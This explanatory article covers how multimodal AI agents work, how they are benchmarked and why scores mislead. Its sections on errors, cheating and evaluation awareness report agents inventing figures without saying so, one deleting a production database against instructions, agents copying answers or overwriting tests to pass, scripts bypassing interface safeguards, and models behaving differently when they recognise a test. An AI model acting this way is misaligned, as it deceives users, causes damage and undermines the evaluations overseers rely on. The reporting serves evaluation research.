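# Multimodal models and autonomous AI agents: what they can reliably do and how their autonomy is assessed

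## What are multimodal models and AI agents, and how do they work?

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, audio and video. Most current ones are large language models (networks that learn to predict the next piece of text) with extra parts that turn other data into a form the network can process. An AI agent is such a model run in a loop. It receives an observation, chooses an action, gets the result, and continues until it stops or someone stops it. The software that supplies the model's tools and carries out its actions is called the harness.

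The term "agent" has no settled definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the company that makes the Claude models, counts any AI system as an agent if it has tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, uses the word for the whole software system, which includes one or more models. Under either definition, a model alone is not an agent, and one model can be part of many different agents.

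### How a model takes in an image

A language model works on tokens, short fragments of text, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. Pictures must also be converted into vectors before it can process them. Google's Gemma 3 does this in the usual way, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures. The model cuts a picture of 896 × 896 pixels into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 × 64, or 4,096 patches. A vision encoder, a separate network of about 417 million parameters, turns each patch into a vector. Averaging neighbouring vectors then reduces the grid to 16 × 16, or 256 vectors, each covering a square 56 pixels wide. Finally, a linear projection (multiplication by a learned matrix) gives these vectors the same length as the language model's own, and they go into the prompt among the words. The language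 model then processes the picture and text together, so when a user asks for the total on a bill, the answer can draw on the patches that show it.

Multimodal models differ in how they process images and in how many tokens each image uses. Of the seven models in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026), six have a vision encoder and a connector, while Gemma 4 12B Unified has no encoder and projects 280 image tokens straight into the language model. According to *VTCBench* (2025), the same image takes 256 tokens in Gemma 3, 784 in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and 1,024 in the older Qwen2.5-VL.

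Resolution sets the first limit. Smaller patches preserve finer detail but lengthen the sequence and add computation. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes this trade-off as the model's "pixel vocabulary". Early open models worked at very low resolution. LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, shrank every picture to 336 × 336 pixels and represented it as 576 tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). At that size, a 3-millimetre digit on a photographed A4 page is between three and four pixels high, which is too few for any later reasoning to recover the number.

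Current models do far better, though they still shrink large pictures. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, an image uses one token per 28 × 28-pixel block, up to 4,784 tokens on Claude 4.7 and later models and 1,568 on the others. Anthropic shrinks larger pictures to the largest size that fits both this limit and a limit on the longer edge. A 12-megapixel phone photo of 4,032 × 3,024 pixels shrinks to about 2,212 × 1,659 pixels on the newer models and 1,269 × 952 on the older ones. A digit 40 pixels tall in the photo ends up about 22 pixels tall on the newer models and under 13 on the older ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can keep the same photo at full size, which takes 11,970 patches by OpenAI's published formula. Both companies still warn developers about small text and rotated images.

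The second limit is the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one call, input and output combined. Images use it up quickly. As Khosla, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *RVLM*, the token count in the standard design grows with pixel area, so a blank margin uses as many tokens as an equal area of text. Their alternative groups similar patches into regions, and it matched or beat an ordinary patch-based model with 21.5% fewer tokens. A full-HD screenshot uses 1,560 tokens on Anthropic's lower resolution tier, so an agent that works by looking at a screen would fill a 200,000-token window with about 128 screenshots, leaving no room for instructions or answers.

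### The agent loop and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), describes the loop inside Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness, the software that runs the loop, builds a prompt from the user's request and its own standing instructions and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call, but this doesn't show that the work is correct.

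Researchers often model the same process as a partially observable Markov decision process. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026), a test of computer-use agents on long office chores, defines it by five parts (S, O, A, T, R): the true states of the computer, the observations the agent receives, the actions it can take, the rule for how an action changes the state, and a reward, which is 1 at the last step if the agent has completed the task and 0 otherwise. The process is "partially observable" because the agent's observations can leave out parts of the true state. For example, a screenshot doesn't show the contents of a closed folder or whether a website really saved a form.

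The model receives a description of each tool that includes its name, a sentence on what it does, and the parameters it accepts. Codex provides a command line, a planning tool and web search, and users can add other tools. A computer-use agent has tools for taking screenshots, clicking and typing. The model also receives instructions, and messages from the provider and developer take priority over the user's.

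An agent's memory is mostly its prompt. Codex sends the whole conversation history with every call, and once the history passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter list meant to represent it. Any such compression can lose a detail that matters later.

Permissions determine which folders the agent may write to, whether it may use the network and when it must ask for approval. Software enforces some of these rules, but others are only instructions in the prompt, which the agent may not follow. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, but Bolin notes that tools from outside servers run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions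 forbidding it.

The last part is a budget, which caps the steps, time, tokens or money the agent can use. This limit matters because agents can be expensive to run. In OS-Marathon, the cheapest agent with non-trivial results cost roughly $5 to $10 per task, and the cost rose in line with the number of documents to process.

The same model can perform very differently depending on its harness. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-5 in one agent framework, and it completed 25% of subtasks correctly (one subtask might be entering a receipt in full). When they gave the agent a recorded human demonstration to consult, the figure rose to 41%. When they instead added a coordinating agent that split up the work, it fell to 16%, because one agent's mistake left the form in a bad state and the next agent started from there.

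### One receipt in six steps

Suppose an employee photographs a taxi receipt for €86.40 and asks an agent to file the claim. Company rules require a manager's signature for claims above €50. The 8 is faint, and the model reads the amount as €36.40.

1. The harness assembles the prompt: the request, the expense rules, the list of tools, and permission to open the receipts folder and use the expense website.

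2. The model asks for the photo. The harness shrinks it to fit the model's limits and adds it to the prompt as image tokens, and the model writes down "taxi, 12 October, €36.40". This is where the agent reads the receipt, and where the error enters.

3. The model asks for a screenshot of the website and returns the coordinates of the "New claim" button. The harness clicks there, and a fresh screenshot shows an empty form.

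4. The model fills in the date, the category and the amount. The next screenshot shows €36.40 in the amount box, which agrees with the model's note, so a check of the form against the note finds nothing wrong.

5. The model applies the signature rule. Since 36.40 is below 50, it leaves the manager's box empty.

6. The model asks the harness to press "Submit". The harness does so at once, or waits for a person's approval, depending on its permissions. The website confirms the claim, the model reports success, and the loop ends.

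Every step after the second is correct given the number the agent had, but the employee still loses €50 and the claim skips a control. To catch the error, the agent would have to recheck the photo, preferably using an enlarged crop of the total, and nothing in the loop forces it to.

Real agents have made worse errors than misreading a digit. Wu and colleagues describe a GPT-5 agent that clicked "Upload Receipt" before it had opened any receipt, then made up the date and the amount. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that could not extract the data from photographed bills, invented plausible figures and delivered them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Both agents ran on 2025 models. Current models read images better, but errors still spread in the same way.

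When an agent processes a stack of receipts, an error on one can also affect the others. An entry in the wrong field can displace the next one, and a single wrong amount makes the final summary wrong. The strongest agent in OS-Marathon, GPT-5.4 with built-in computer use, filled in 68% of individual fields correctly but completed 11.5% of whole tasks, compared with 83% for people. OpenAI has since replaced that model, so the gap between its field and task scores is more informative than the scores themselves.

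### Capability, reliability and autonomy

Suppose the company lets the same agent submit a hundred claims without approval, and the agent gets eighty right and twenty wrong.

The agent can clearly file an expense claim. A demonstration video would show real footage of one of the eighty successful attempts.

Its reliability is poor, but the success rate alone is not enough to judge how poor. Rabanser and colleagues break reliability into consistency (whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task), robustness (whether it copes when wording or conditions change), predictability (whether its confidence matches its results) and safety (how bad its failures are). They measure outcome consistency for a single task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated attempts that succeed, then average the scores over all tasks. An agent that always fails on handwritten receipts, which make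 up a fifth of the pile, and always succeeds on printed ones has a consistency of 1, because p is 0 or 1 for every receipt. An agent that fails at random one time in five on any receipt has p = 0.8 throughout and scores 0.36. Both file 80% of claims correctly, but the company can manage the first agent by sending handwritten receipts to a clerk, while it would have to check everything the second agent files.

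The company chose to give the agent high autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and argues that developers can set it separately from capability (a later section covers the levels). Adding an approval step would not make the agent better at reading receipts, but a person would review the twenty bad claims before they were paid, and would catch them only by looking at the photos. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which is the range of things an agent can do. A program that can only call a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day with nobody watching.

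In practice, the three affect one another. An agent that stops to ask when a digit is unclear gives up some autonomy but becomes more reliable if it picks the right moments to ask. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautioned that it may not be stopping at the right moments. The three still need separate measurements because a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

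### From chat models to agents, 2022 to 2026

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, took in text and returned text, and left any action to the user. In 2023 developers began to connect models to tools by having the model write a structured request that ordinary software then executed. Reasoning models followed in 2024, beginning with o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. This made longer plans more practical. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of computer use, in which the model reads screenshots and sends back mouse and keyboard commands. This let it operate programs that nobody had adapted for it.

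Agent products came out in 2025, including OpenAI's Operator, which combined GPT-4o with reinforcement learning for controlling a screen. By February 2026, Anthropic was describing systems of several agents that operate autonomously for hours. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented it largely through multistep professional work such as valuation workbooks and legal assignments. Similar models also control robots, which a later section covers.

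Developers treat agents as the next step partly because someone still has to do the work after a chat model answers, and that work is expensive. Wang and colleagues hired 48 freelancers for 16 office tasks at an average of $24.79 a task; an open-source agent attempted the same tasks for $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. On tasks that both humans and agents completed, the agents needed 88% less time. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower, and the price excludes the cost of checking their results, which is probably large. Freelancers who used AI for single steps worked 24% faster than those without it, while those who handed it whole tasks worked 18% slower, partly because of time spent verifying and debugging.

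The economic case for agents depends heavily on how much checking they need, and developers have begun to publish relevant figures. OpenAI reports that, in one test of spreadsheet and report analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

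## How is an agent tested, and when can its score be trusted?

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks with a procedure for running an agent on them and deciding whether it succeeded. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, each of the 500 tasks comes from a real bug report or feature request in an open-source Python project. The environment is a copy of the project's code, and the starting state is the code before the developers made the change. The agent receives the text of the report or request and edits the code. The scorer is a set of automatic tests that the agent never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some of these tests fail on the old code and pass on a correct fix, while others check that the rest of the program still works. The agent's code must pass all of them.

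Whoever runs the benchmark then chooses a harness, a budget and how many times to run each task. These choices can change a score as much as switching to a new model does.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for trusting an agent's benchmark score. The first, task validity, is that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The second, outcome validity, is that a passing result means the agent actually did the task. The paper turns these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had task-validity flaws, seven had outcome-validity flaws, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

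### What each way of scoring misses

Many benchmarks score an agent by checking the final state after the run, for example whether the booking database contains the right flight. The main advantage of this method is that it accepts any route to the goal, but it doesn't show why the final state is right. In τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty replies passed all of these tasks, so it scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

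Final-state scoring can also make an agent's score too low. OSWorld, a test of computer use, included tasks on live websites. Changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points.

Automatic tests are easy to run and repeat, but they check only what someone thought to test. KernelBench tests how well agents write programs for graphics chips by comparing each program's output with a correct program's output on random numbers. The numbers vary, but the size and memory layout of the data stay the same, so programs that would fail on other layouts still pass. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstates correctness by about 31 percentage points. Searching an answer for the expected text is an even weaker test. On a few τ-bench tasks, an agent could pass by copying out the whole database.

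It may not be possible to write a test for a memo or a slide deck, so many benchmarks have a model grade the work against a rubric. A model judge can handle wording that nobody anticipated, but it also makes errors. In WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, the judge accepted an empty reply where the reference answer was "N/A". Together with loose text matching, this inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2%. The error was modest, but nobody knew its size because the benchmark's developers had not measured the judge's accuracy. A judge that sees only a finished spreadsheet is also unlikely to detect invented figures.

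Human experts can recognise a good solution that no test or rubric covers, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. When OpenAI had five engineers review each suspect task in another coding benchmark, it needed a procedure for settling disputes. Disagreement becomes a bigger problem as tasks get longer and vaguer. Lee points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that people may not agree afterwards on whether such work was done well.

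Any of these scorers can give all-or-nothing marks or partial credit. Suppose an agent has to enter the date, category and amount of each of five receipts and then report the total, which makes 16 checks.

| Run | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads one amount, so the total is wrong too | 0 | 14 of 16 (87.5%) |
| Never opens the receipts | 0 | 0 of 16 (0%) |
| Gets everything right but deletes a colleague's claim | 1 | 16 of 16 (100%) |

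Binary scoring gives the first two runs the same score, although an employee could fix the first in a minute. Partial scoring separates them, but a score of 87.5% suggests the task is almost done when the company is about to pay the wrong sum. Both methods give full marks to the most harmful run because none of the 16 checks covers the colleague's claim. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that scorers also check parts of the environment that the agent had no reason to touch.

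Some benchmarks weight errors by their seriousness. On Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments, a submission with a material factual error scores zero on the main measure, according to IBTimes UK. But Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) note in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

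### A score belongs to a model and its harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. An agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score compares the number of actions it takes with a human baseline. In September 2026, the benchmark's developer tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

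The two harnesses differ in what the model retains between requests. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

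OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar result for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. It scored 38.3% when its reasoning was retained and the history was compressed. OpenAI had an interest in that finding, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support it.

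The Standard figure compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter figure is closer to what a customer gets from a product with those features switched on. Comparing one model's adapter figure with another's Standard figure is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% (adapter) with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% (Standard) spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Astra's Standard figure is 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over 7.8%.

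The broadest evidence on harnesses comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for which Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. On a set of website tasks, GPT-5 in one harness cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, yet their accuracy differed by two points. Because both the model and the harness differed, this comparison can't isolate the harness's effect. A cleaner test used the same models in a general-purpose harness and in one built for the benchmark. The specialised harness did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified and in 9 of 12 on a benchmark of reproducing scientific papers, but the general-purpose one was usually cheaper.

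Kapoor and colleagues also found that Claude models did better in one web harness and OpenAI models in the other. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, ran every model in the same command-line harness instead of each developer's own. This removes one source of difference between models but doesn't guarantee a fair ranking, because the harness may still suit some of them better than others.

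Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy. In 21 of 36 comparisons, raising a model's reasoning effort left accuracy the same or lower. The most expensive model offered the best accuracy for its price on only one of the nine benchmarks. The rankings of these 2025 models are out of date, but a score is still hard to interpret without its cost. A buyer might prefer the model that scored 27% on one science benchmark to the one that scored 30% at about five times the price.

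### Broken tasks and leaked answers

A task is broken if a correct solution fails or a wrong one passes. In early 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the ones its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description in 59.4% of the 138.

Most of these tests required details that the task never mentioned. One test imported a function by a specific name, so a working solution that named it differently failed immediately. Other tests covered extra features. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests checked fixes for three.

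The 59.4% applies only to the difficult problems that OpenAI selected, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If all of those required luck or inside knowledge to solve, the highest realistic score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave little room to measure progress.

The models' training data may have included the tests or their answers, a problem called contamination, because the projects and their fixes are public and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the description didn't require, and the model's reasoning contained information about the option from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All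 three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, though it didn't estimate how many points contamination had added.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a set of 731 public tasks drawn from project histories in a similar way. Frontier models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited this benchmark and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. In one review, AI agents examined flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers reviewed flagged tasks separately and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they would have missed any fault that the filter overlooked.

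The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task in which the description specified one space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed.

If 27 to 34% of tasks are broken, only 66 to 73% are sound, so the model with the top score, 80.3%, must have passed some of the broken ones. Tests that accept incomplete work could explain part of this, as could contamination or lucky guesses about hidden requirements. An agent can therefore lose points for correct work and gain them for wrong work, and the total doesn't show how much of each happened.

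OpenAI had a commercial reason to criticise SWE-Bench Pro. Its coding agent with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on that benchmark and 64 to 84 on other tests, according to The Decoder. But Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro for a different reason before OpenAI published its audit.

### Cheating

Artificial Analysis found that some models had copied the correct fix from the project's change history instead of working it out. Researchers call it cheating, reward hacking or specification gaming when a model gets a passing score in a way the task's designers did not intend. These terms apply even if the model did not intend to deceive. After the firm replaced the benchmark, OpenAI's agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on Artificial Analysis's coding index and overtook Anthropic's agent with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

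To look for cheating, Kapoor and colleagues had a language model search the full records of what agents did (their trajectories) and checked a sample of its findings by hand. On one web-research benchmark, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the published answer key or the answers in a paper. On two science benchmarks, agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to get past the tests. A reader who saw only the scores could not tell these runs from honest successes.

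Some benchmarks let an agent greatly inflate its score by cheating, even if nobody has seen one do it. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests where the agent could overwrite them. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace them with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count runs in which they catch an agent cheating. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks properly, copies the answer to 10 and fails 30. Its score is 70% if the copied answers count as successes, 60% if they count as failures and 67% if the evaluator removes those tasks. The 70% figure includes ten tasks the agent didn't solve itself, but the 60% figure probably understates its ability, since it might have solved some of those ten honestly. A later section discusses three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon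 that raise the same issue.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were which. The models' AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The newest model from each of the three big developers did best.

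An AUROC of 0.89 does not mean that a model recognises 89% of tests. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the result doesn't show how often a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. Part of the signal may also come from writing style, because the identity of the model that wrote each real-use record explained 11% of the variation in those records' ratings.

Researchers have also counted how often models mention, without being asked, that they are being tested, and the rates vary widely. Li and colleagues cite earlier reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming (covertly working against its developers), and that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate in its own test environments. All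 these counts are lower bounds on how often models recognise a test, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six models represented test prompts and real prompts differently internally, regardless of what they wrote.

A model that recognises it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. On a test of ability, it might deliberately underperform, or it might use that knowledge to cheat. On a test of behaviour, it might act well because it thinks someone is watching, or act badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

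Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of test runs, recognises 80% of the tests and always behaves well when it recognises one. All the misbehaviour then comes from the other 20% of runs, where the rate is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If the agent treats real work like a test it hasn't recognised, its users can expect that 5% rate. With 95% recognition the rate would be 20%, and with full recognition the test results would provide no information about real use. Nobody can make this correction in practice, because neither the recognition rate nor its effect on behaviour is known, and AUROC doesn't provide either.

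Evaluators already treat evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a practical problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, according to the OpenAI report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

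An agent's recognition that it is being tested probably distorts results most in tests of safety and restraint. An agent that recognises an expense-filing exercise as a test still has to read the receipts correctly to pass. But in a test of whether it would stay within its permissions when unsupervised, that recognition alone may change how it behaves.

### What a trustworthy report states

To interpret an agent's score, a reader needs to know the exact model, its reasoning setting, the harness and the budget. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence of reliability applies only to the configuration tested, so a change to the prompt, tools or model means retesting whatever it affects.

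Test conditions matter most when a report compares two systems. At the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI put it 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK reports that Astra ran at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that had used a fallback model. If Fable averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, its score on all 122 could be from 46% to 54%. Astra would still lead, but possibly by only about two points.

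The number of tasks and runs determines how precise a score can be. If an agent passes half of 122 tasks, its score has a 95% confidence interval of about 9 percentage points on either side, assuming the tasks are a random sample of the work of interest. Testing two agents on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty about the difference between them, and repeated runs show how much an agent varies on a single task. Confidence intervals can be very wide. Lee reports an estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

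ARC Prize's results for Astra list the harness, reasoning setting and total cost for every score. This is better reporting than most, but it lacks uncertainty intervals. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% with low reasoning. Without repeated runs, a reader can't tell whether low reasoning hurt performance or the difference was noise.

Finally, someone has to read the trajectories, and the report should state how many they read, how they chose them and how they counted cheating. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for their τ-bench runs when they found that one harness, taken from the benchmark's official code, included real test questions among its examples. They discarded the results from that harness. Zhu and colleagues also recommend publishing the scores of simple baselines alongside the agent's score. One of the simplest baselines is an agent that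 does nothing.

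## What can agents do with images, documents and computer screens?

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software, such as a browser or a spreadsheet program, in place of a person. It runs in the loop described earlier. The observation is usually a screenshot, and the action is a click at specific coordinates, some keystrokes or a few lines of code.

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, gave every model screenshots and paused for three seconds after each action. Claude models acted through Anthropic's computer-use tool, while the others wrote short Python commands to move the mouse and type. Some agents could also send several actions in one turn, which cut Claude Opus 4.8's turns per task from 191 to 103 without lowering its score. However, an agent that does this can't see whether the first action worked before it takes the second.

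### Pixels, page structure and scripts

An agent that works from pixels can use almost any program a person can, including old ones with no programming interface. But it has to convert a step such as "press Save" into exact screen coordinates, and it has only what was visible when the harness took the screenshot. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a promotional pop-up drifts across a travel site. The agents aimed correctly at the close button, but it had moved by the time the click arrived.

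Other agents read the page's structure. A web page has a document object model (DOM), a tree that lists its headings, links and form fields, and operating systems keep a similar accessibility tree for screen readers. The model receives text such as "button, Submit" and picks the element by name, so it doesn't need coordinates. However, these trees are incomplete. A map or a drawing canvas, for example, may appear as a single item with no description of what is on it. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that the DOM can reveal meaning that pixels obscure, while screenshots preserve visual relationships missing from accessibility trees.

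A third approach, often much faster, is to write a script that edits the files or calls the program's API (its interface for other software). In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files and made about 150 tool calls per task. Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between scripts and the screen and made nearly 600 calls per task.

Scripts fail when the result depends on something the application does or enforces. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying XML directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 worked closer to the visible program and kept the workbook intact, but missed a colleague's approval. Scripts can also bypass on-screen controls. Across 216 runs of these two models, Yuan and colleagues found that the agent bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%.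 Some of these shortcuts may be harmless, but a company that relies on a confirmation screen as a safeguard can't assume the agent will open it.

Many agents now combine these methods. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent mouse and keyboard tools and a command line on the same machine. The combination works only if the agent settles on a method. MiniMax M3 spent 24% of its effort switching approaches without progress, the highest share among the four models compared. It scored zero in 45% of its runs. Yuan and colleagues had one run per model, so the switching may be a symptom of a weaker model rather than the cause of its failures.

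### Where the errors come from

To complete a screen task, an agent has to read the screen, find the right control, remember what it has learned, plan the next step and check the result. A score of zero doesn't show which of these steps failed. Dong and colleagues studied 150 runs that five public benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models reviewed all 150, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them. The researchers set aside the runs in which the benchmark was at fault or the evidence was unclear, then classified the other 122 by the earliest error that made the run fail.

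| Earliest decisive error | Share of 122 failures |
|---|---|
| Repeating an action that has no effect | 29.5% |
| Repeating a failed plan without finding another | 16.4% |
| Violating the task's instructions | 14.8% |
| Clicking the wrong place or control | 7.4% |
| Stopping too early | 6.6% |
| Giving a tool the wrong input | 4.9% |
| Planning around a feature that doesn't exist | 4.1% |
| Checking badly or not at all | 3.3% |
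| Losing information from an earlier step | 1.6% |
| Other or unclear | 11.5% |

In one of these runs, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". Only about one failure in 14 began with a misplaced click, so more accurate clicking alone would have prevented few of these failures.

The exact shares are less certain than the table suggests. The two AI reviewers agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The scheme has no category for misreading an image, so an error such as misreading an amount would be counted under another heading. Most of the runs also came from a 2025 collection of fairly short tasks, which gave agents little time to forget anything.

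Grounding, the skill of finding the right control on a screen, is easy to test by itself. For *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025), Li, Meng and colleagues asked people with at least five years' experience of a professional program to capture screenshots during their normal work, mark one target in each and write an instruction for it. In each of the 1,581 items, the model receives the screenshot and the instruction, and passes if it chooses a point inside the target. The average target covers 0.07% of the image, compared with 2.01% in an earlier test, ScreenSpot. On a full-HD screen, those areas would be squares about 38 and 204 pixels wide.

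The best model scored 18.9% when the benchmark came out in January 2025. Much of the difficulty was resolution. Li and colleagues raised that model's score to 48.1% by having GPT-4o suggest which part of the screen to search and giving the model enlarged crops. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 92.7% for Astra without tools, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

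A 7% miss rate would still be serious if a single miss ended the task. An agent that had to make 30 such clicks in a row would succeed about 10% of the time (0.927³⁰). Real tasks are easier, because most buttons are larger and the next screenshot usually shows a miss. The agent still has to notice that nothing happened, and agents failed to notice this in the most common type of failure described above.

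**Reading charts, documents and video.** Public tests of chart reading, such as CharXiv, pair a figure from a scientific paper with questions about it. Tests of long video, such as Video-MME, use clips of up to an hour. The model only has to answer questions, so its mistakes can come from bad reasoning but not from a bad click. Document tests have become closer to office work. In one AA-AnalystAgent assignment described by IBTimes UK, the model has to calculate what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport by finding the right figures in its expenditure reports and adding them up. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the test's questions correctly in all five attempts. Its average over single attempts must be at least that high, but an analyst who asked once couldn't tell a consistently correct answer from a lucky one.

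The newest models read dense notation much better than earlier ones. On a test of transcribing string-quartet scores, where 1 is a perfect transcription, OpenAI reports 0.84 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, an agent that reads a drawing correctly may still fail to use it correctly. In an OSWorld 2.0 task, agents read the dimensions from an engineering drawing and built a plausible support bracket in a design program, but its geometry was wrong.

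Video is also hard to process because it contains so many images. At one frame per second, an hour of film is 3,600 images. Even at 256 tokens per image, the smallest allocation among the models described earlier, that is about 920,000 tokens. A system therefore usually has to skip frames or shrink them, and it misses anything that happens between the frames it keeps. When OSWorld 2.0 required agents to reproduce a video edit, they worked from still frames and lost the timing of the transitions.

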